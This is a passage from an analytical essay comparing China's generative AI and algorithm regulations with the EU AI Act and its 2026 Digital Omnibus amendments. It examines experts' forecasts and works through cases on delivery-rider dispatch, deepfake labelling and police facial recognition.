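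The new wording on responsibility helped companies less than the other changes did. It replaced an undefined term in the draft with "producer of online information content", an established term from the CAC's 2019 rules on the online content ecology. But Sun and Zeng find the term a poor fit, because the 2019 rules were meant for people who write and publish something, while a chatbot answers whatever its users ask. Article 22 still counts companies that offer their models through programming interfaces as providers, so Toner's objection applies to services that reach the public.

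The exemption in Article 2 is probably the most important change for industry. A factory can use a model internally without following the measures. An expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account also supported businesses supplying such technology to each other. Companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime had commented on the draft, and Sun and Zeng think this feedback influenced several revisions.

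Makers of general chatbots gained much less. They could hardly argue that their products had no public opinion properties, so they still needed a security assessment and a filing. The final text no longer explicitly requires these before launch, but companies seem to have treated them as a licence. By early September 2023, according to Sun and Zeng, eleven companies had reportedly completed filings and "received approval" to offer their services to the public.

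### Cars, toasters and training data

Creemers wrote about the draft in the DigiChina forum. He does not appear to have published anything on the final measures, and in the Kalavinka interview he discussed generative AI without mentioning them. His comments below therefore apply to the draft, which the regulators later changed considerably.

He found the draft "in a way" unsurprising because the CAC had issued very similar rules for all kinds of online content since it gained authority over the field in 2014. Those rules had the same lists of prohibited content, liability for the main service providers and security requirements. Angela Huyue Zhang gives evidence for this in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 working paper that counts more than 30 earlier regulations on online content and traces the security assessments back to 2017.

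His description fits the rules on output better than those on training data. The CAC was using familiar legal tools for a new task. Toner thought Article 7 went well beyond the deep synthesis rules, which barely covered training data. Triolo added that generative AI posed a new problem for the censors, because blocking keywords would not work on a system that composes its own answers.

Creemers expected censorship to limit what Chinese chatbots could talk about, but he gave more weight to industrial policy in predicting what companies would build. That policy treated generative AI as something to add to existing products and services. Baidu had announced partnerships with carmakers and makers of household goods for its chatbot, Ernie. Creemers therefore expected Chinese services to develop in a "more delineated, task-specific manner", because people don't usually ask a car or household appliance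 for political opinions. He also expected the technology to support healthcare and education in places short of doctors and teachers, in line with the state's five-year plan. He thought Chinese AI would make fewer headlines than Western AI but have ample government support.

Zac Haluza, another of the draft's translators, expected something similar for a different reason. He thought companies might choose regulatory "safe zones", such as industrial, administrative and IT tools, where they were unlikely to generate anything politically sensitive. The final measures exempted business use, which made these zones safer and gave companies an even stronger reason to do what Creemers and Haluza predicted.

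Developers were already short of training data, and Toner thought that demanding, vague rules would most likely make it hard for Chinese companies to assemble the huge datasets they needed to keep up with foreign competitors. She allowed that the rules might instead give them an advantage by forcing them to develop better filters.

### Rules as a signal to industry

Zhang thinks the final measures offer the Chinese public little protection, because they mostly repeat existing law and leave the difficult questions open. For example, they forbid companies to infringe intellectual property in training without defining what counts as infringement. In her view, their main effect was to signal to investors, officials and judges that the leadership wanted the industry to grow. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation, and Articles 5 and 6 promote cooperation on data, chips and computing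 power.

She also explains why the state would want to send such a signal in 2023. The economy was in a slump, the campaign against technology companies had frightened investors, and American export controls were cutting off advanced chips. The government also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which gives it little reason to regulate them strictly. But she warns that leniency could leave regulation lagging behind the technology until there are accidents or even disasters.

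The softened articles are good evidence for Zhang's claim about the signal. She also suggests that the supporters of AI development had won an argument inside the government, but she infers this from the text and from the number of ministries that signed it. The authorities were not lenient about political content, however. Zhang reports that they stopped Tencent and Ant Group from offering ChatGPT in early 2023, and that Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

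Creemers and Zhang both saw industrial policy as central. Creemers expected it to steer companies towards particular uses, while Zhang thought the regulation itself had become a tool of industrial policy that would help AI companies in general, including chatbot makers.

### The forecasts in 2026

Censorship turned out as Creemers expected, though this was the easiest of his predictions to make. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square protests or Taiwanese independence, according to Lithuania's State Security Department. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that Ernie's answer to a question about the camps in Xinjiang dismissed investigations by the media and human rights groups as "rumours".

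The forecast that services would be narrow and task-specific has held up badly. In its September 2026 campaign, the CAC singled out Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, all general-purpose chatbots or assistants. DeepSeek and Qwen also compete abroad as alternatives to ChatGPT. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* dates the quiet spread of DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi to 2025. All three are families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt to almost any purpose.

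ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 went viral with realistic scenes of characters such as Spider-Man, and Disney and Paramount sent legal demands to stop, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese AI video tool unsettles Hollywood*. Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers on CNN about Sundance 2.0* (2026), which misnames the tool, reports Creemers's comment that such apps become potentially more harmful as they become more capable. In the earlier Kalavinka interview, he saw "a bit of a hype cycle" in generative AI and expected much of the doomsaying to prove unfounded.

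Creemers was more accurate about the state's priorities. Digital Watch notes that Beijing continues to put AI and robotics at the centre of its economic strategy. Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers in Times Higher Education* (2025) quotes him making the same point about companies in March 2025, when he said that the government expects them to support its development goals. But he wrongly assumed that building AI into industry would produce narrow services. A carmaker can install a general model, which lets the driver ask the car for relationship advice.

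Toner's fear that Chinese developers would fall behind has not come true either. Analysts cited by Digital Watch think Chinese models now match American ones at the frontier. That slightly overstates their progress, since the best American models were still some months ahead in late 2026, but Chinese companies clearly found enough data to compete. However, Toner was writing about a draft that required companies to guarantee the quality of their data, and regulators dropped that requirement three months later. Creemers's mistake is harder to excuse, because his forecast rested mainly on industrial policy, which the final measures reinforced.

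Zhang's view that the rules would not hold the industry back fits these results best, although the results cannot show how much the measures contributed. Her claim that the public gets little protection needs some qualification by 2026. The labelling rules and the campaign against impersonation protect people from some kinds of deception. A national standard in force since September 2026 also holds businesses responsible for what their AI customer service tells people, so they can no longer refuse to keep a promise by saying that an AI's answer does not represent the company.

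## China's approach compared with the European Union's, 2021–2026

Creemers made his main comparison of Chinese and European regulation in September 2021, when Schoenmakers asked him whether the draft algorithm rules limited the government's own use of algorithms, for example in facial recognition. "Not in these regulations," he replied. He said that Chinese rules nearly always serve a purpose, and that officials who want a particular outcome write detailed, "fairly micro-managerial" rules to get it. In Europe, he said, privacy is a constitutional right that people hold against other individuals, companies and governments. He called this "a rule of principle, not of purpose".

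Creemers thought the Chinese method made regulators more agile, because they could leave an industry alone while it was small and step in once it had grown. His Chinese contacts had told him some years earlier that the government was doing this because it did not want to stifle young internet companies and expected to understand later what it needed to regulate. A practice that caused little trouble among 100 million users might need new rules once the service had a billion.

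In his comments for DigiChina a few weeks earlier, Creemers pointed out that the draft was not meant for government bodies. He saw the same pattern in the Personal Information Protection Law. Chinese legislators were giving people more rights as consumers and employees, but taking care not to create "strong enforceable rights" against the state.

Yet Creemers also told Schoenmakers that the EU's aims, especially in consumer protection, were "not far removed" from China's, because both faced the same problem and it had only so many solutions. He meant the EU's existing consumer rules and its package on digital services and markets, which was not yet law. He did not mention the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed that April.

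Creemers appears to have said very little about the Act since. In the Kalavinka Advisors interview, he expected it to "do a lot to harmonize" Europe's approach to AI, including on intellectual property, but he thought Europe's prospects depended more on money, market incentives and data. He did not compare the Act with the Chinese rules. The analysis below, which applies his distinction to the Act, is not his own.

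### How the AI Act works

*Preparing for compliance*, by Dorwart, Qu and colleagues, describes the EU's AI Act as an attempt to regulate the design, deployment and use of AI comprehensively. The Act sets duties by level of risk. At the highest level, it bans practices such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

High-risk systems rank below banned ones and are of two kinds. Some are safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. The others are for uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

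A third group of systems has only transparency duties. Chatbot providers, for example, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI systems face few obligations. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

The EU's AI Act can apply to public bodies, because the definitions of "provider" (roughly, the supplier) and "deployer" (the user) in the amended text both include public authorities (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A council that uses AI to decide who receives benefits therefore has duties under the Act. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them.

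Under the EU's AI Act, a company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. Each member state decides to what extent regulators can fine its own public authorities. The maximum fine under China's algorithm provisions is 100,000 yuan.

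The duties take effect in stages. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, changed several of the dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including the disclosure of deepfakes |
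| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

### A delivery company's dispatch algorithm

In China, a food delivery company must design its dispatch system to protect riders' pay, rest and holidays. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces this duty to a 2020 magazine article about how delivery algorithms exploited riders and put them in danger. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year the CAC had included a provision on workers in its draft. This is a rule of purpose in Creemers's sense, since regulators wrote it to address a particular problem.

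Under the AI Act, whether an algorithm that assigns work to riders is high-risk depends largely on how it chooses them. Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a scheduling system that gives the best shifts to workers who are punctual, highly rated and rarely decline an offer, and a ride-hailing system that cuts the pay of drivers with poor ratings. The Commission does not treat a system as high-risk if it only tells couriers which areas will be busy and they can ignore the advice without consequences.

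By the same logic, a system that sends each order to the nearest available rider and does not score riders' performance would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Its riders could be just as rushed and badly paid as riders whose company rates them.

If the system is high-risk, the company still has until December 2027 to comply. The duties cover how people build, test and supervise the system, while labour law governs pay and rest. The EU also has a separate law on platform work, which gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

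About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The EU law on their rights is a directive, so workers don't get its full benefit until member states write it into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all but four countries missed the deadline of 2 December 2026.

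China has had a specific rule for delivery riders since March 2022, but the platforms changed some of their practices only under further pressure from the CAC in 2026.

### A deepfake video

If a campaign group in China uses a face-swapping app to put a politician into an invented scene and posts the video, the app's supplier must remind the group about consent and add both a visible and a hidden label. The platform must check for the labels.

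Under the AI Act, the app's supplier has to mark the video in a form that machines can detect, and the group has to disclose that the video is artificial. The Omnibus gave suppliers of older tools until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output but did not postpone the disclosure duty, as the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

China and the EU label synthetic content in similar ways, which supports Creemers's remark that there are few solutions to the same problem. Both combine a hidden mark with a notice to viewers, and both reserve the notice mainly for content that could deceive. China requires the notice on videos that might confuse or mislead the public. The EU's definition of a deepfake requires that it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

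The Chinese and EU rules differ more on who has to act. The AI Act does not require platforms to look for labels, and under it someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons does not have to disclose it. The Act also does not generally require a reminder about consent, although other EU laws may protect the person in the video.

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers apps designed for this purpose. It also covers general image generators that can easily produce such material, if their suppliers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The explanatory text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests training the model to refuse such requests and filtering its output. Suppliers must also respond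 when people find ways around these safeguards.

The ban applies mainly to suppliers. It also forbids deliberate use, but the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities, so a teenager who makes such a picture of a classmate would probably fall under national criminal law instead.

Chinese law has a similar effect, but on different grounds. Article 4 of the generative AI measures includes obscene output in a list of forbidden content, whether or not the person shown consents. The EU ban instead protects a person's control over their own image, a difference that fits Creemers's distinction well.

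### Facial recognition by police

The three Chinese regulations apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a police camera that recognises faces, but the Personal Information Protection Law does. Article 33 extends that law to state bodies, and Article 34 limits them to the data they need for their legal duties. Article 26 allows recognition equipment in public places only if it is needed for public security and marked with clear signs.

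The test in Article 26 formally limits the police, but it is unlikely to stop them from installing cameras, because they install them for public security. The law does not require them to get a court's permission. If a state body breaks the law, a higher body or a data protection regulator orders a correction and the officials responsible face discipline, whereas a company can face a very large fine. Creemers told Schoenmakers that there were also limits on which government departments could install such systems, mostly at regional level. Sheehan includes facial recognition among the subjects that China has regulated since then.

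The AI Act starts from a ban. Police may not use AI to identify people in public spaces in real time, except for three purposes:

- to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- to find someone suspected of certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for these purposes, the police can use the technology only if their country has passed a law that allows it. They have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval, but they have to apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

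The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. The Act treats such searches as high-risk, so the main duties begin in December 2027. Under the national security exemption, an intelligence service could run the same cameras without following the Act, provided it used them only for national security.

### How far the distinction holds

The police case, which concerns whom the rules bind, is the strongest support for Creemers's distinction. European legislators restricted police and companies in the same law and required the police to seek outside approval. Chinese legislators left police use to a broad test that the authorities largely apply to themselves.

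The distinction describes how the rules look less well. The AI Act has purposes of its own, and Article 1 lists the functioning of the EU's internal market first, ahead of fundamental rights. Much of the Act is also as specific as any Chinese rule. Annex III, for example, covers systems that rank emergency calls and detect cheating in exams.

The ban on nudification apps combines both approaches. Parliament and the Council said they were reacting to the spread of these apps, much as the CAC reacted to chatbots. But they justified the ban as a way to protect victims' dignity and private life, and explained why it was a proportionate limit on free expression and the freedom to run a business.

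China's Personal Information Protection Law is a general law that covers companies and the state, which is consistent with Creemers's remark that China "very rarely" makes general rules. In the Kalavinka interview, he said that Chinese data protection law had "obviously been inspired" by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Laws with similar wording can have different priorities, however. Gómez-Hernández and García García's *Anti-scale regulations* calls the Chinese law quite different from the GDPR and points to the government's security assessments of data transfers.

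China's generative AI measures went from draft to binding rule in four months. The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which is quick by EU standards. The EU's high-risk duties will have taken more than six years from the Commission's original proposal. Creemers was right that Chinese regulators can move faster, but surely this is partly because they were issuing departmental rules, whereas the EU's changes needed the agreement of its Parliament and its member states' governments.

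### One general law or many specific rules

Creemers compared Chinese and EU rules by why legislators make them and whom they bind. In the 2023 DigiChina forum, Sheehan instead compared them by how much technology a single rule covers. He called China's approach "vertical" because each regulation deals with one application of AI or a small group of them, and the EU's "horizontal" because the AI Act covers most applications at once.

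According to Sheehan, vertical rules can address a specific problem precisely, but regulators have to write new ones whenever the technology or its uses change, as the CAC did for chatbots. But the CAC could work quickly by reusing tools such as the algorithm filing system.

A horizontal law such as the EU's AI Act leaves fewer gaps than separate rules for particular technologies. China's generative AI measures don't cover a factory that uses a generative model internally to rate its workers. The AI Act covers internal use and would classify the same system as high-risk.

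The delay of the high-risk duties showed a drawback of the EU's approach. A general requirement, such as accuracy, has to work for an exam-marking system as well as a police database, so companies need technical standards that specify what to do in each case. The standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for checking systems were all late, and Parliament and the Council gave these delays as reasons for the postponement. According to the National Law Review, the new date of December 2027 applies to AI in employment and law enforcement, among other fields, so it affects both the dispatch algorithm and police searches of recorded footage.

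The Omnibus passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Gómez-Hernández and García García wrote that when the Commission first proposed the delay, supporters saw it as a realistic way to keep Europe competitive, while critics saw it as a retreat from Europe's commitment to rights. The two researchers thought the EU was moving towards innovating first and regulating later. That resembles what Creemers's contacts had told him about China's early treatment of its internet companies, although the EU kept its bans in force and added new ones.

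China may be moving in the other direction. In early 2024, Sheehan wrote that the country was debating a single national AI law. It has not passed one, and CEPA's *China walks perilous AI tightrope* says Beijing has so far avoided a broad law like the EU's. In November 2026, the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* on the Chinese news site ifeng.

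China could legislate faster without passing a single general law on AI. Its drafts of July 2026 each deal with a particular subject, and China Briefing gives new sector-specific rules as one reason for stricter enforcement in 2026. Safety standards for the whole life cycle would be closer to the EU's model if they applied to every kind of AI system. But a general law that bound only companies would still not cover the state, which was the difference Creemers stressed in 2021.
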